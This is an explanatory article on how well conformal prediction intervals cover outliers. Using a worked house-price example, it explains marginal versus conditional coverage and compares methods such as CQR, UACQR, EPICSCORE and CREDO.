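# Coverage of conformal prediction intervals on outliers

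## What does a conformal prediction interval guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's single best guess into a range of plausible values. Someone predicting a house price, for example, chooses in advance how often the intervals should contain the true price, say 90% of the time, and gets an interval instead of one number. The method works with any predictive model and needs no assumption about the shape of the data distribution. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s on. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), its main appeal is that it gives formal guarantees for modern machine learning models, most of which are too complicated to analyse directly.

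The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. Unusual cases are few and have little effect on that average, so the intervals can cover 90% of cases overall and still miss most of the unusual ones.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version. Suppose a model predicts house prices in one city from features such as floor area and number of bedrooms. Let x be the features of a house, y its sale price and f(x) the model's prediction.

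1. Divide the past sales into two parts, and fit the model on one part only.
2. For each of the n houses in the other part, the calibration set, compute a conformal score: a number that grows as the price fits the prediction worse. The simplest choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the n scores and pick the one with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the error rate that the user accepts (0.1 for 90% coverage), and the brackets mean "round up". The score at that rank is the threshold, q.
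4. For a new house, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

The split matters because a model's errors on its own training data tend to be smaller than its errors on new data. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that intervals built from those training errors can fall far short of their stated coverage.

Suppose the calibration set holds ten houses, and the model missed their prices by 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14, 18, 21, 30 and 47 thousand dollars. For 90% coverage, (10+1) × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the tenth smallest error, 47 thousand. If the model predicts 300 thousand for a new house, the interval runs from 253 to 347 thousand. For 80% coverage, the rank is 9 (8.8 rounded up), so the threshold is 30 thousand and the interval runs from 270 to 330 thousand. For 95% coverage, the rank is 11, but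 there are only ten errors, so by convention the threshold is infinite and the interval is the whole number line.

The formula uses n+1 rather than n because the new house also has an error, though it is not yet known. With the ten calibration houses, that makes eleven errors. If the new house is drawn in the same way as the calibration houses, its error is equally likely to hold any of the eleven ranks. The ninth smallest calibration error is at least as large as 90% of the calibration errors, but the chance that the new error is no larger than it is only 9/11, or 81.8%. Using the tenth as the threshold raises that chance to 10/11, or 90.9%.

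As long as no two scores tie, coverage equals ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1). With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, coverage is 90.01%. The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration set, so its threshold is large and its intervals are wide, but they still cover 90% of new houses on average.

### Exchangeability and the marginal guarantee

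In symbols, with C(x) for the interval at input x, the guarantee for a new pair (X, Y) is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

A conformal prediction interval guarantees marginal coverage under one assumption, that the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw depends on the others. Calibrating on sales from one decade and predicting prices in the next will usually violate the assumption.

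The scores have to be exchangeable, not just the raw data. Suppose an analyst fits two models, keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, and then computes the threshold from that same set. The houses are still exchangeable, but the scores are not, because the analyst chose the model using the calibration houses and not the new one, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The probability also averages over the calibration set, which is a random draw. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show how much coverage varies from one calibration set to the next. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. With ten points, it varies far more. The threshold in the house example is the largest of ten errors, so true coverage falls below 80% whenever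 all ten come from the smallest 80% of possible errors. If the draws are independent, this happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### Coverage at a particular input

A buyer looking at one particular house would want a stronger property, conditional coverage, which requires the stated rate at every input x separately:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the difference between marginal and conditional coverage with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a treatment will lower their blood pressure. If the ranges have 95% marginal coverage, they could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. Conditional coverage would rule this out, but when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee it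 for every data distribution and still give useful intervals.

Split conformal prediction with absolute errors is especially prone to this problem because it puts the same margin around every prediction. In the example, a studio flat and a twelve-bedroom mansion both get plus or minus $47,000, which is probably wider than the studio needs and far too narrow for the mansion. *Conditionally valid Probabilistic Conformal Prediction* (Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how average coverage can hide overcoverage in some regions of the input space and undercoverage in others. Lei and colleagues prove that if the noise is the same everywhere and the model converges to the true average response, the constant-width interval approaches conditional coverage as the sample grows. Prices of mansions and studios are unlikely to meet those conditions, so many methods use scores that let the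 width vary with the input.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Varying the width sensibly requires some idea of where the errors will be large, and errors have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the response that more data would not remove. For example, two nearly identical houses on one street can sell for different prices because one seller was in a hurry. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the model can be wrong about the typical price of a certain kind of house, perhaps because the training data contained only three of them. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces machine learning's use of the two terms to older work on uncertainty in modelling, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) survey attempts to formalize the distinction in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

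One common formalisation splits the variance of a prediction in two. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and suppose that the training data leave a range of values of θ plausible. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write the split, for a response y at input x, as

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ]).

The aleatoric term, E[Var(y | x, θ)], is the spread of prices that remains even if θ is known, averaged over the plausible values of θ. The epistemic term, Var(E[y | x, θ]), measures how much the predicted average price changes with θ. For an ordinary house, every plausible model might predict close to 300 thousand, so the epistemic term is tiny. For the mansion, one model might predict 900 thousand and another two million. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) links epistemic uncertainty to a shortage of data, including data on rare events,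 and this link is the reason to expect epistemic uncertainty to be useful for outliers.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the formula suggests. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random for a model that ignores the physics of the throw and predictable for one that tracks it in enough detail. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as whatever more data would remove, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a case where no amount of data from the model's own deployment setting would remove the uncertainty, while a single sample from another setting would.

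The absolute error |y − f(x)| combines the two sources. A calibration error of 47 could come from a seller in a hurry or from a house whose price the model predicts badly, and the threshold is the same either way.

### Three things called outliers

People use the word "outlier" for at least three different situations, and a conformal guarantee means something different in each.

The mansion is a rare input from the same distribution as the calibration houses. It is in the same city and on the same market, but few houses resemble it.

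A farmhouse in another country, run through the same model, is an input from another distribution, where the relation between floor area and price may be quite different. Such an input is usually called an out-of-distribution point.

Finally, the input can be ordinary and the response unusual, as when an ordinary three-bedroom house sells to the owner's nephew for a third of its value. Researchers who write about conformal prediction often have this sort of mismatch in mind. Angelopoulos and colleagues, for example, show that conformal prediction is equivalent to testing, for each candidate price, whether the house and that price together look like an outlier compared with the rest of the data.

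A 90% interval should miss the nephew's purchase. Nothing about the house suggests an unusual price, and widening every interval enough to cover such sales would make the intervals useless. From here on, "outlier" therefore means a case like the mansion or the farmhouse, where the features alone show that the house is unusual.

Mansions are exchangeable with the calibration houses in the sense that they make up about the same small share of past sales as of new ones. The marginal guarantee holds on average over all houses, including mansions, but it sets no minimum coverage for mansions alone. More sales from the same city would eventually help, since some of them would be mansions.

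Exchangeability fails for the farmhouse, so its error is no longer equally likely to hold each of the eleven ranks. It could easily be larger than all ten calibration errors. If most new houses were foreign farmhouses, even average coverage could fall to any level. Collecting more sales from the original city does not fix this. Haußmann and colleagues class this kind of domain shift as epistemic too, and caution that whether an uncertainty estimate rises under a shift depends on the method.

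### What a 90% average allows

For outliers from the same distribution, simple arithmetic shows how little the marginal guarantee rules out. Suppose that 5% of test points are outliers. Then

marginal coverage = 0.95 × (coverage on typical points) + 0.05 × (coverage on outliers).

Each of these combinations gives exactly 90%, up to rounding:

| Coverage on typical points | Coverage on outliers | Covered per 1,000 test points |
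|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 100% | 850 typical + 50 outliers |
| 90% | 90% | 855 typical + 45 outliers |
| 92% | 52% | 874 typical + 26 outliers |
| 94.7% | 0% | 900 typical + 0 outliers |

There are nineteen typical points for each outlier, so one extra percentage point of coverage on typical points offsets a loss of nineteen on outliers. If coverage on typical points rises by two percentage points, coverage on outliers can fall from 90% to 52% without changing overall coverage. Coverage on outliers can range from 0% to 100% while coverage on typical points changes by about five percentage points.

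A simple error distribution can produce the row with 92% coverage on typical points and 52% on outliers. Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation 2.5 times as large on outliers as on typical points. The threshold that gives 90% coverage overall is then about 1.75 typical standard deviations, mostly determined by the typical points because they supply 95% of the calibration scores. This threshold covers 92% of typical points. On outliers it is only 0.7 standard deviations, so it covers 52% of them.

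The intervals can miss every point in a group that makes up 5% of the population, because the guarantee allows them to miss 10% of all points. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the limiting case, in which the intervals never cover a group of exactly 10% and always cover everyone else. A group that makes up 20% of the population must have at least 50% coverage, even if the intervals cover all of the other 80%. If outliers make up 1% of points, the intervals can miss all of them while covering only 90.9% of typical points. That is less than one percentage point above the target and well within the 88% to 92% range that chance alone produces with 1,000 calibration points.

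## How do methods widen intervals where the model is uncertain?

Methods that vary the interval width still use the split conformal procedure, but they replace the absolute error with another score so that each house gets its own margin.

For any score s(x, y), the interval is the set of responses whose score does not exceed the threshold:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

The interval therefore contains the true price exactly when the score of the true price is at most q. The rank argument for marginal coverage still applies, as long as nobody used the calibration houses to construct s. This average guarantee holds however good or bad the uncertainty estimate is, but the estimate determines which houses get wide intervals and how wide the intervals must be to meet the guarantee.

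*Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Rossellini, Barber and Willett, 2024) describes the same argument with nested intervals. Each input has a family of intervals, chosen before looking at the calibration set, that grow with a parameter t from the empty set to the whole number line. The method increases t until the intervals contain at least (1−α)(n+1) of the n calibration responses. The marginal guarantee holds for any such family.

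This section uses one invented example, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. The calibration set is the same ten houses as before, with errors from 3 to 47. The target coverage is 90%, so the threshold is always the largest of the ten scores. The model predicts 300 for an ordinary new house and 1,400 for a mansion. Plain split conformal prediction, with the absolute error as its score, gives both houses a margin of 47, so the mansion's interval runs from 1,353 to 1,447.

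### Dividing the error by an uncertainty estimate

The simplest change is to divide the absolute error by an estimate σ(x) of how large errors tend to be at x:

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x), with interval f(x) ± q·σ(x).

A score of 2 now means that the model missed by twice the usual amount for that kind of house. Suppose the ten calibration houses have these values:

| Error | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 21 | 30 | 47 |
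|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Error ÷ σ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The threshold of 2.0 comes from the house with an error of 30, not the one with an error of 47. If σ is 12 for the ordinary house and 120 for the mansion, their intervals are 276 to 324 and 1,160 to 1,640, respectively.

Only the relative sizes of σ across houses affect the intervals. Doubling σ for every house halves every score and the threshold, so the intervals stay the same. If σ is the same for every house, the method gives the same intervals as plain split conformal prediction.

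The guarantee of at least 10/11 average coverage also holds when σ is bad. If the second row of the table is reversed, so that the houses with the smallest errors get the largest σ, the largest score is 47/10 = 4.7. The ordinary house then gets a margin of 56, and a mansion with a mistaken σ of 5 gets a margin of 24, even though the mansion should get the wider one.

Which kind of uncertainty widens the interval depends on how σ is estimated. Lei and colleagues fit a second model on the training data to predict the size of the absolute error from x. This residual model mainly picks up aleatoric uncertainty, since it can only learn that errors are large where it has seen large errors. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequence in a simulation. It places 85% of the points in two dense, low-noise bands, with x between 0 and 1.5 and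 between 8 and 10, and scatters the rest over a noisy region in between. Almost no points fell between 7 and 8, yet the intervals there stayed narrow. The residual model, like the predictor, averaged over the ten nearest neighbours, so near x = 8 many of the neighbours probably came from the low-noise band.

The same thing can happen to the mansion. If the model fitted the three mansions in the training data closely, the residual model might estimate σ as 20 for the new mansion. Its margin would then be 40, narrower than the 47 from plain split conformal prediction.

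An ensemble combines several models fitted to different samples of the training data or from different random starts. Its σ reflects epistemic uncertainty and is large where the models disagree. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs less compute. Dropout randomly switches off some units of a neural network during training, and leaving it on at prediction time gives a slightly different answer on each pass. The standard deviation over N passes serves as σ. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (Cocheteux, Moreau and Davoine, 2025) uses this method to put intervals around the estimated position and orientation of a vehicle's camera relative to its laser scanner. The paper deliberately leaves noise out of σ because, in this setting, noise comes mostly from small timing differences between the sensors and matters much less than the model's own error.

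House prices are different. In a neighbourhood with thousands of sales and very erratic prices, an ensemble would agree on the average, so σ would be small and the intervals too narrow. The absolute error reflects both uncertainty about the average and the variation of prices around it, so a good σ for this score has to include both. The square root of the two-term variance formula in the previous section is one candidate.

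### Conformalized quantile regression

Another approach, quantile regression, predicts the range directly. The a-quantile at x is the price that a fraction a of houses with features x sell below. Quantile regression estimates it by minimising the pinball loss, which is a·(y − ŷ) when the true price y is above the guess ŷ and (1 − a)·(ŷ − y) when it is below. At a = 0.95, a guess that is 10 too low gives a loss of 9.5, while a guess that is 10 too high gives a loss of 0.5. The average loss is smallest when about 19 in 20 prices fall below the guess.

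The 5% and 95% quantiles together form a 90% interval whose width varies with x. With the true quantiles this interval would have conditional coverage. With estimated ones it has no finite-sample guarantee, and neural networks in particular can cover far fewer points than intended. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, add the guarantee with a conformal step. Their method, CQR, uses the score

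s(x, y) = max{q_lo(x) − y, y − q_hi(x)},

where q_lo and q_hi are the estimated quantiles. If the price lies outside the estimated interval, the score is its distance from the nearer end. If the price lies inside, the score is negative, and its size is the distance to the nearer end. The final interval is

[q_lo(x) − q, q_hi(x) + q].

A positive threshold widens the estimated interval and a negative one narrows it. Negative thresholds occur because some quantile regressors, such as quantile forests, often produce intervals that are too wide. Romano and colleagues prove marginal coverage for any quantile estimator. The usual rank argument applies because their score function depends only on the training data.

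In the example, suppose the estimated interval extends 25 on either side of the prediction for the first nine calibration houses and 40 for the tenth. The house with an error of 30 scores 5, the one with an error of 47 scores 7, and the other eight have negative scores. The threshold is 7, so CQR extends each interval by 7 at both ends. If the estimated intervals are 275 to 325 for the ordinary house and 1,300 to 1,500 for the mansion, the final intervals are 268 to 332 and 1,293 to 1,507.

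The mansion's interval is wider only because the quantile model predicts that mansion prices vary more, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The model may have learned this from three sales, but CQR's correction for possible errors in the quantiles is 7 at each end, the same as for the ordinary house.

CQR-r rescales the correction. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, divide the CQR score by the width of the estimated interval, w(x) = q_hi(x) − q_lo(x), so that the final interval is

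[q_lo(x) − q·w(x), q_hi(x) + q·w(x)].

The house that scored 5 has a width of 50, so its new score is 5/50 = 0.10. The one that scored 7 has a width of 80, so its new score is about 0.09, and the threshold is 0.10. The resulting interval is 270 to 330 for the ordinary house and 1,280 to 1,520 for the mansion. A related version, CQR-m, divides by the distance from each quantile to the estimated median, which can produce extremely wide intervals when that distance is close to zero.

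Rossellini and colleagues argue that CQR-r scales the correction by the wrong kind of uncertainty. The gap between the quantiles, w(x), already accounts for noise, so the correction should follow the likely error in the quantiles themselves. In their example, a medical study has a poorly represented group that happens to have a narrow range of outcomes. CQR-r adds little to that group's intervals because w(x) is small, even though its quantiles are the least certain.

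### Disagreement within an ensemble

Rossellini and colleagues propose an alternative called uncertainty-aware CQR (UACQR). Both of its versions start from an ensemble of B estimates of each quantile.

UACQR-S (S for scaling) has the same form as CQR-r, with a different multiplier. The average of the B estimates gives q_lo(x) and q_hi(x), their standard deviations give g_lo(x) and g_hi(x), and the interval is

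[q_lo(x) − t·g_lo(x), q_hi(x) + t·g_hi(x)].

In the example, suppose the standard deviation is 5 for the ordinary house and the first nine calibration houses, 10 for the tenth, and 100 for the mansion. The two positive scores become 5/5 = 1 and 7/10 = 0.7, so t = 1. The ordinary house's interval is 270 to 330, the same as with CQR-r, but the mansion's is 1,200 to 1,600.

The intervals widen only if t is positive. If the ensemble's average interval already covers about 90% of the calibration houses, t is close to zero and UACQR-S, CQR and CQR-r all return nearly the same intervals. If it covers more than 90%, t is negative, and UACQR-S narrows intervals most where the ensemble disagrees most. With t = −0.5, the mansion's interval would shrink from 1,300–1,500 to 1,350–1,450, while the ordinary house's would lose only 2.5 at each end. The average coverage guarantee holds in all of these cases.

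UACQR-P (P for percentile) uses the ensemble members directly. Sort the B estimates of the lower quantile, sort the B estimates of the upper quantile, and take

[the (B+1−t)-th smallest lower estimate, the t-th smallest upper estimate].

With nine models and t = 7, for example, the interval runs from the third-lowest estimate of the lower quantile to the third-highest estimate of the upper one. By convention, the interval is empty at t = 0 and covers the whole number line at t = B + 1, so the family is nested and the guarantee applies. The intervals widen where the nine models are far apart, but no finite interval can extend past the most extreme estimates. If even t = 9 leaves too many calibration houses uncovered, the next setting, t = 10, gives every house an infinite interval.

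Fitting hundreds of models takes a lot of computation, so Rossellini and colleagues suggest ensembles that need less. A quantile forest already contains many trees, and each can supply its own estimate. For a neural network, they use the predictions after each pass through the training data, on the theory that networks learn the easy regions early and keep changing their predictions in the hard ones. They warn that all of these methods measure variance and not bias. If the members of an ensemble share the same mistake, their predictions will differ little.

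### EPICSCORE

Each method so far has its own score. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues introduce EPICSCORE, which takes any existing score and replaces it with a percentile that measures how unusual the score would be for a house like this one.

1. Fit the model and choose a base score s(x, y), such as the absolute error or the CQR score.
2. Divide the calibration set into two parts. On one part, compute the base scores and fit a Bayesian model of how the score depends on x. The fit gives a posterior distribution, meaning a weighting of the parameter values θ by how plausible they are given these data, D.
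3. Average the score distribution over the posterior to get the predictive distribution F(s | x, D) = ∫ F(s | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.
4. On the other part, compute the new score s′(x, y) = F(s(x, y) | x, D), which lies between 0 and 1, and take the threshold t as usual.

Converting t back to the scale of the base score gives each input x its own threshold, F⁻¹(t | x, D). If the base score is the absolute error, the interval is f(x) ± F⁻¹(t | x, D).

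Suppose the Bayesian model expects the absolute error to be about 12 for the ordinary house, with a standard deviation of 10, and about 60 for the mansion, with a standard deviation of 80. Take both distributions as bell curves, which is crude for a quantity that cannot be negative. An error of 40 is then at the 99.7th percentile for the ordinary house and at the 40th for the mansion. With t = 0.9 the margins are 12 + 1.28 × 10 ≈ 25 and 60 + 1.28 × 80 ≈ 162. (The paper's own formula for the bell-curve case moves the expected error into the centre of the interval, which does not follow from its general formula. The calculation here uses the general one.)

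The interval's width reflects both noise and epistemic uncertainty. Each F(s | x, θ) includes the noise, and averaging over θ spreads the distribution out where the data leave many values of θ plausible. The epistemic uncertainty is about the score's distribution and comes from the calibration houses used in step 2. A mansion gets a wide interval if those houses include few mansions, or if the mansions they include have large errors.

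The coverage guarantee still holds because the houses used to set the threshold are not used to fit the Bayesian model. A poor Bayesian model gives badly distributed widths but the same average coverage. Fitting it does leave fewer calibration points for setting the threshold. Cabezas and colleagues reserve 30% of the calibration set for the threshold when the sample is small and at most 1,000 points when it is large, and they fit the Bayesian model on the rest. Only the reserved points count toward n in the 1/(n+1) term that limits overcoverage.

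### CREDO

EPICSCORE averages over the plausible models. Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026) argue in *CREDO* that averaging can hide disagreement between the models, and they build intervals from the set of plausible models instead. Statisticians call such a set of plausible probability distributions a credal set.

Averaging the predictions of plausible models can give a much narrower interval than taking the full range of their intervals. Suppose nine of ten models predict that the errors for some house follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the tenth predicts a standard deviation of 300. The 90% interval is ±16 for each of the nine and ±493 for the tenth. Averaging the ten distributions gives a 90% interval of about ±27, so the tenth model has little effect. Taking the full range of the intervals gives ±493, unless the method discards the tenth model as extreme.

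#### The envelope

CREDO starts from B draws of the parameters from a posterior distribution, fitted on the training data alone. Each draw gives an estimate of the lower quantile and an estimate of the upper quantile at x. In the main implementation the draws are 1,000 passes through a quantile neural network with dropout left on. Some extreme draws will be flukes, so CREDO trims them. With a trimming level γ between 0 and 1,

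- ℓ(x) is the γ/2 quantile of the B lower estimates,
- u(x) is the 1 − γ/2 quantile of the B upper estimates.

The envelope is the range from ℓ(x) to u(x). A small γ discards few draws and leaves a wide envelope. As γ approaches 1, ℓ(x) and u(x) approach the median estimates, and the envelope stops reflecting the disagreement among the draws.

Before any conformal step, the envelope contains the central interval of every model in the credal set, so under each of those models it covers the response with at least the nominal probability, 1 − α₀. Averaged over the whole posterior, including the discarded draws, the coverage probability is at least (1 − γ)(1 − α₀). Both bounds are calculated under the model, so the envelope can cover far less if the model is wrong.

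#### The scarcity score

Many Bayesian learners do not become much less certain where training data are scarce. Regression trees, for instance, tend to predict a constant beyond the last training point, and the posterior draws may all extrapolate in the same flat way. CREDO's adaptive version therefore trims less in these regions.

To measure scarcity, it standardises the features and finds the distance r_k(x) from x to its k-th nearest training input. It compares this with the median and the 95th percentile of the same distance across the training set, r₅₀ and r₉₅:

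sc(x) = (r_k(x) − r₅₀) / (r₉₅ − r₅₀).

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The score is 0 for a house with a typical distance to its neighbours and 1 for a house at the 95th percentile. An S-shaped function then converts it to a trimming level. With the default constants,

γ(x) = 0.75 − 0.65 / (1 + e^(−sc(x))).

The number of neighbours is k = 6.672 · n^(4/(4+d)), rounded up, where n is the sample size and d is the number of features. For 1,000 training houses and eight features, k is 67. A mansion with two similar mansions nearby still counts as isolated, because the 67th neighbour is an ordinary house far away.

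The formula keeps γ(x) between 0.1 and 0.75, and Cabezas and colleagues describe γ(x) as close to 0.75 in well-supported regions. With the default constants, it rarely gets that close. A house at the median distance gets 0.75 − 0.325 = 0.425, and half of the training houses get less. Since a distance cannot be negative, sc(x) cannot fall below −r₅₀/(r₉₅ − r₅₀). Even γ(x) = 0.72 requires sc(x) ≈ −3, which is possible only if the 95th percentile of the distances is at most about a third above the median.

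#### The conformal correction

The last step is the same as in CQR, with the envelope in place of the estimated quantiles. The score is max{ℓ(x) − y, y − u(x)}, the threshold is τ, and the interval is

[ℓ(x) − τ, u(x) + τ].

The envelope uses only the training data, and γ(x) uses only the features of the new house and the training houses. So marginal coverage holds no matter how poor the posterior, the distance measure or the trimming constants are.

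In the worked example, suppose the estimates of the ordinary house's lower quantile follow a bell curve centred on 275, and the estimates of its upper quantile follow one centred on 325, both with a standard deviation of 5. For the mansion, the curves are centred on 1,300 and 1,500, both with a standard deviation of 100. Suppose also that the median neighbour distance is 1 and the 95th percentile is 2. The ordinary house is at the median distance, so sc = 0, and the mansion is at a distance of 5, so sc = 4.

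- Ordinary house: γ = 0.425, so the ends of the envelope are at the 21st percentile of the lower estimates and the 79th percentile of the upper ones. That is 0.8 standard deviations out, and the envelope runs from 271 to 329.
- Mansion: γ = 0.112, so the ends are at about the 6th and 94th percentiles. That is 1.59 standard deviations out, and the envelope runs from 1,141 to 1,659.

If the envelope extends 29 on either side of the prediction for each of the first nine calibration houses and 45 for the tenth, the two largest scores are 30 − 29 = 1 and 47 − 45 = 2. So τ = 2, and the final intervals are 269 to 331 and 1,139 to 1,661.

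#### Splitting the width

CREDO also divides the width of each interval into three parts:

width = U_A + (u − ℓ − U_A) + 2τ.

U_A, the aleatoric part, is the average width of the individual draws' intervals. The epistemic part is how much wider the envelope is than that average, and 2τ is the conformal correction.

| | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Calibration | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary house | 50 | 8 | 4 | 62 |
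| Mansion | 200 | 318 | 4 | 522 |

The split shows why an interval is wide, which a rescaled score does not do directly. Data from more mansion sales should shrink the 318 and leave the 200 roughly unchanged.

The epistemic part also depends on the trimming constants. With the same posterior but the ordinary house's γ, the mansion's envelope would run from 1,220 to 1,580 and its epistemic part would be 160. But if all 1,000 draws agreed on the mansion, every trimming level would give the same envelope.

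The calibration part, τ, can be negative. The envelope is normally wider than the average draw's 90% interval, so if the model's quantiles are accurate, it covers more than 90% of houses and τ falls below zero to compensate. A negative τ moves both ends of every interval inward by the same amount, so the mansion keeps nearly all of its epistemic widening. In UACQR-S, a negative t narrows the intervals most for the houses with the most disagreement.

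With the same ten calibration houses, the methods in the example give these intervals:

| Method | Ordinary house | Mansion | What sets the extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split conformal | 253–347 | 1,353–1,447 | Nothing; the margin is constant |
| Error ÷ σ, residual model | 276–324 | 1,360–1,440 | Mostly noise in the training data |
| Error ÷ σ, ensemble | 276–324 | 1,160–1,640 | Disagreement about the predicted price |
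| CQR | 268–332 | 1,293–1,507 | Estimated noise |
| CQR-r | 270–330 | 1,280–1,520 | Estimated noise, counted again in the correction |
| UACQR-S | 270–330 | 1,200–1,600 | Noise, plus disagreement about the quantiles |
| CREDO, adaptive | 269–331 | 1,139–1,661 | Noise, disagreement and distance to other houses |

The sizes of these differences depend on the inputs, which are invented. All seven rows have the same guarantee of at least 10/11 coverage on average, but the width of the mansion's interval ranges from 80 to 522. The guarantee therefore can't be used to choose among the rows for the mansion.

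### What the conditional coverage theorems assume

Several of these methods also have theorems about coverage at each particular input. These theorems are all asymptotic, meaning they apply as the amount of data grows without limit, and none gives a sufficient sample size.

Sesia and Candès prove that CQR, CQR-r and CQR-m intervals approach the true quantile interval if the data are independent draws from one distribution, the scores have positive density around zero, and the estimated quantiles converge to the true ones in mean squared error. Rossellini and colleagues note that the result extends to UACQR-S. Mean squared error averages over all inputs, so an estimator can have a very small error overall while being badly wrong on a small group. Sesia and Candès's definition of asymptotic conditional coverage also allows poor coverage on a small group, because coverage must approach 90% only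 on a set of inputs whose probability approaches 1. At any finite sample size, the inputs outside that set may be the outliers, such as mansions.

For EPICSCORE, Cabezas and colleagues assume that the predictive distribution F(s | x, D) converges to the true distribution of the score, uniformly over all scores and all inputs. Including rare inputs makes the conclusion stronger but the assumption harder to satisfy, because the Bayesian model has to be able to represent the true distribution at every x. Two of the three versions they test, one based on regression trees and one on Gaussian processes, model the score as a bell curve. If the base score is an absolute error, it is never negative, so a bell curve cannot match its distribution exactly and the assumption fails for those versions however large the calibration set is. A more flexible model can come closer. Assuming this convergence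 also amounts to assuming that the epistemic uncertainty has disappeared.

CREDO's theorem has the most conditions. The nominal level of the envelope must equal the conformal level, α₀ = α. The data must be independent draws from a distribution in the model family, with a single true parameter value θ*. The posterior must concentrate on θ* as the training set grows, the quantiles must vary continuously with θ at θ*, and the true distribution of responses must have no jumps or flat stretches near its quantiles. Under these conditions, the envelope converges to the true quantile interval, τ goes to zero, and coverage approaches 1 − α at almost every x.

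For outliers, the key assumption is that the model is correct. If one parameter value governs all houses and the model family contains the truth, then sales of ordinary houses help to determine θ*, which also determines the price distribution of mansions. This assumes away the concern that ordinary sales might reveal little about mansions. The dropout implementation may also fail the condition on the posterior. It switches off 30% of the units in each hidden layer on every pass, however large the training set, so the draws need not converge on a single answer.

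## Why can a wider interval still miss an outlier?

In the house example, one method gave the mansion a margin of 40 thousand dollars and another gave it 261 thousand. If covering 90% of mansions requires a margin of 400 thousand, both margins are too narrow, even though both methods satisfy the marginal guarantee.

### How wide the interval has to be

Take the normalised score |y − f(x)| / σ(x) with threshold q. The interval f(x) ± q·σ(x) contains the response exactly when the absolute error is at most q·σ(x), so coverage at x is

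P(|Y − f(x)| ≤ q·σ(x) | X = x).

Let Q(x) be the (1−α)-quantile of the absolute error at x. For a 90% target, it is the margin that catches nine errors in ten at that input. If the errors vary continuously, coverage at x equals 1−α when

q·σ(x) = Q(x).

Because the threshold is the same for all inputs, the equation holds everywhere only if σ(x) is proportional to Q(x). Suppose nine in ten errors are below 40 thousand for ordinary houses and below 400 thousand for mansions. Then σ must be ten times as large for mansions. If it is only three times as large, a threshold that suits ordinary houses gives mansions a margin of 120 thousand, which is wider than the margin for ordinary houses but less than the 400 thousand needed.

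Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, apply this condition by dividing the score by an estimate of Q(x) itself. With the true Q(x), a threshold of 1 would give at least the target coverage at every input. They estimate Q(x) on one part of the calibration set, and their bound on the remaining coverage error depends on how accurate that estimate is and how many calibration points remain.

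The same reasoning applies to any score. Coverage at x is right when the (1−α)-quantile of the score at x equals the threshold. CQR and CREDO add the same amount to both ends of every interval, so their coverage is right everywhere only if their estimated intervals fall short by the same amount everywhere. If CQR's quantiles are about 7 thousand too tight for ordinary houses and 150 thousand too tight for mansions, calibration adds about 7 thousand to each end of every interval, and the intervals for mansions remain too narrow.

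### Outliers with errors three times as large

Suppose that the errors on typical points follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, that 5% of points are outliers whose errors have standard deviation 3, and that the target is 90%. Only the ratio between σ on outliers and σ on typical points matters, so let σ be 1 on typical points. With a large calibration set, the threshold q solves

0.95 × P(|Z| ≤ q) + 0.05 × P(|Z| ≤ rq/3) = 0.90,

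where Z is a standard bell-curve variable and r is the value of σ on outliers.

| σ on outliers (r) | Threshold = typical margin | Outlier margin | Typical coverage | Outlier coverage | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant width) | 1.77 | 1.77 | 92.4% | 45% | 1.77 |
| 1.5 | 1.72 | 2.59 | 91.5% | 61% | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 3.37 | 90.8% | 74% | 1.77 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 4.93 | 90.0% | 90% | 1.81 |
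| 4 | 1.63 | 6.51 | 89.6% | 97% | 1.87 |

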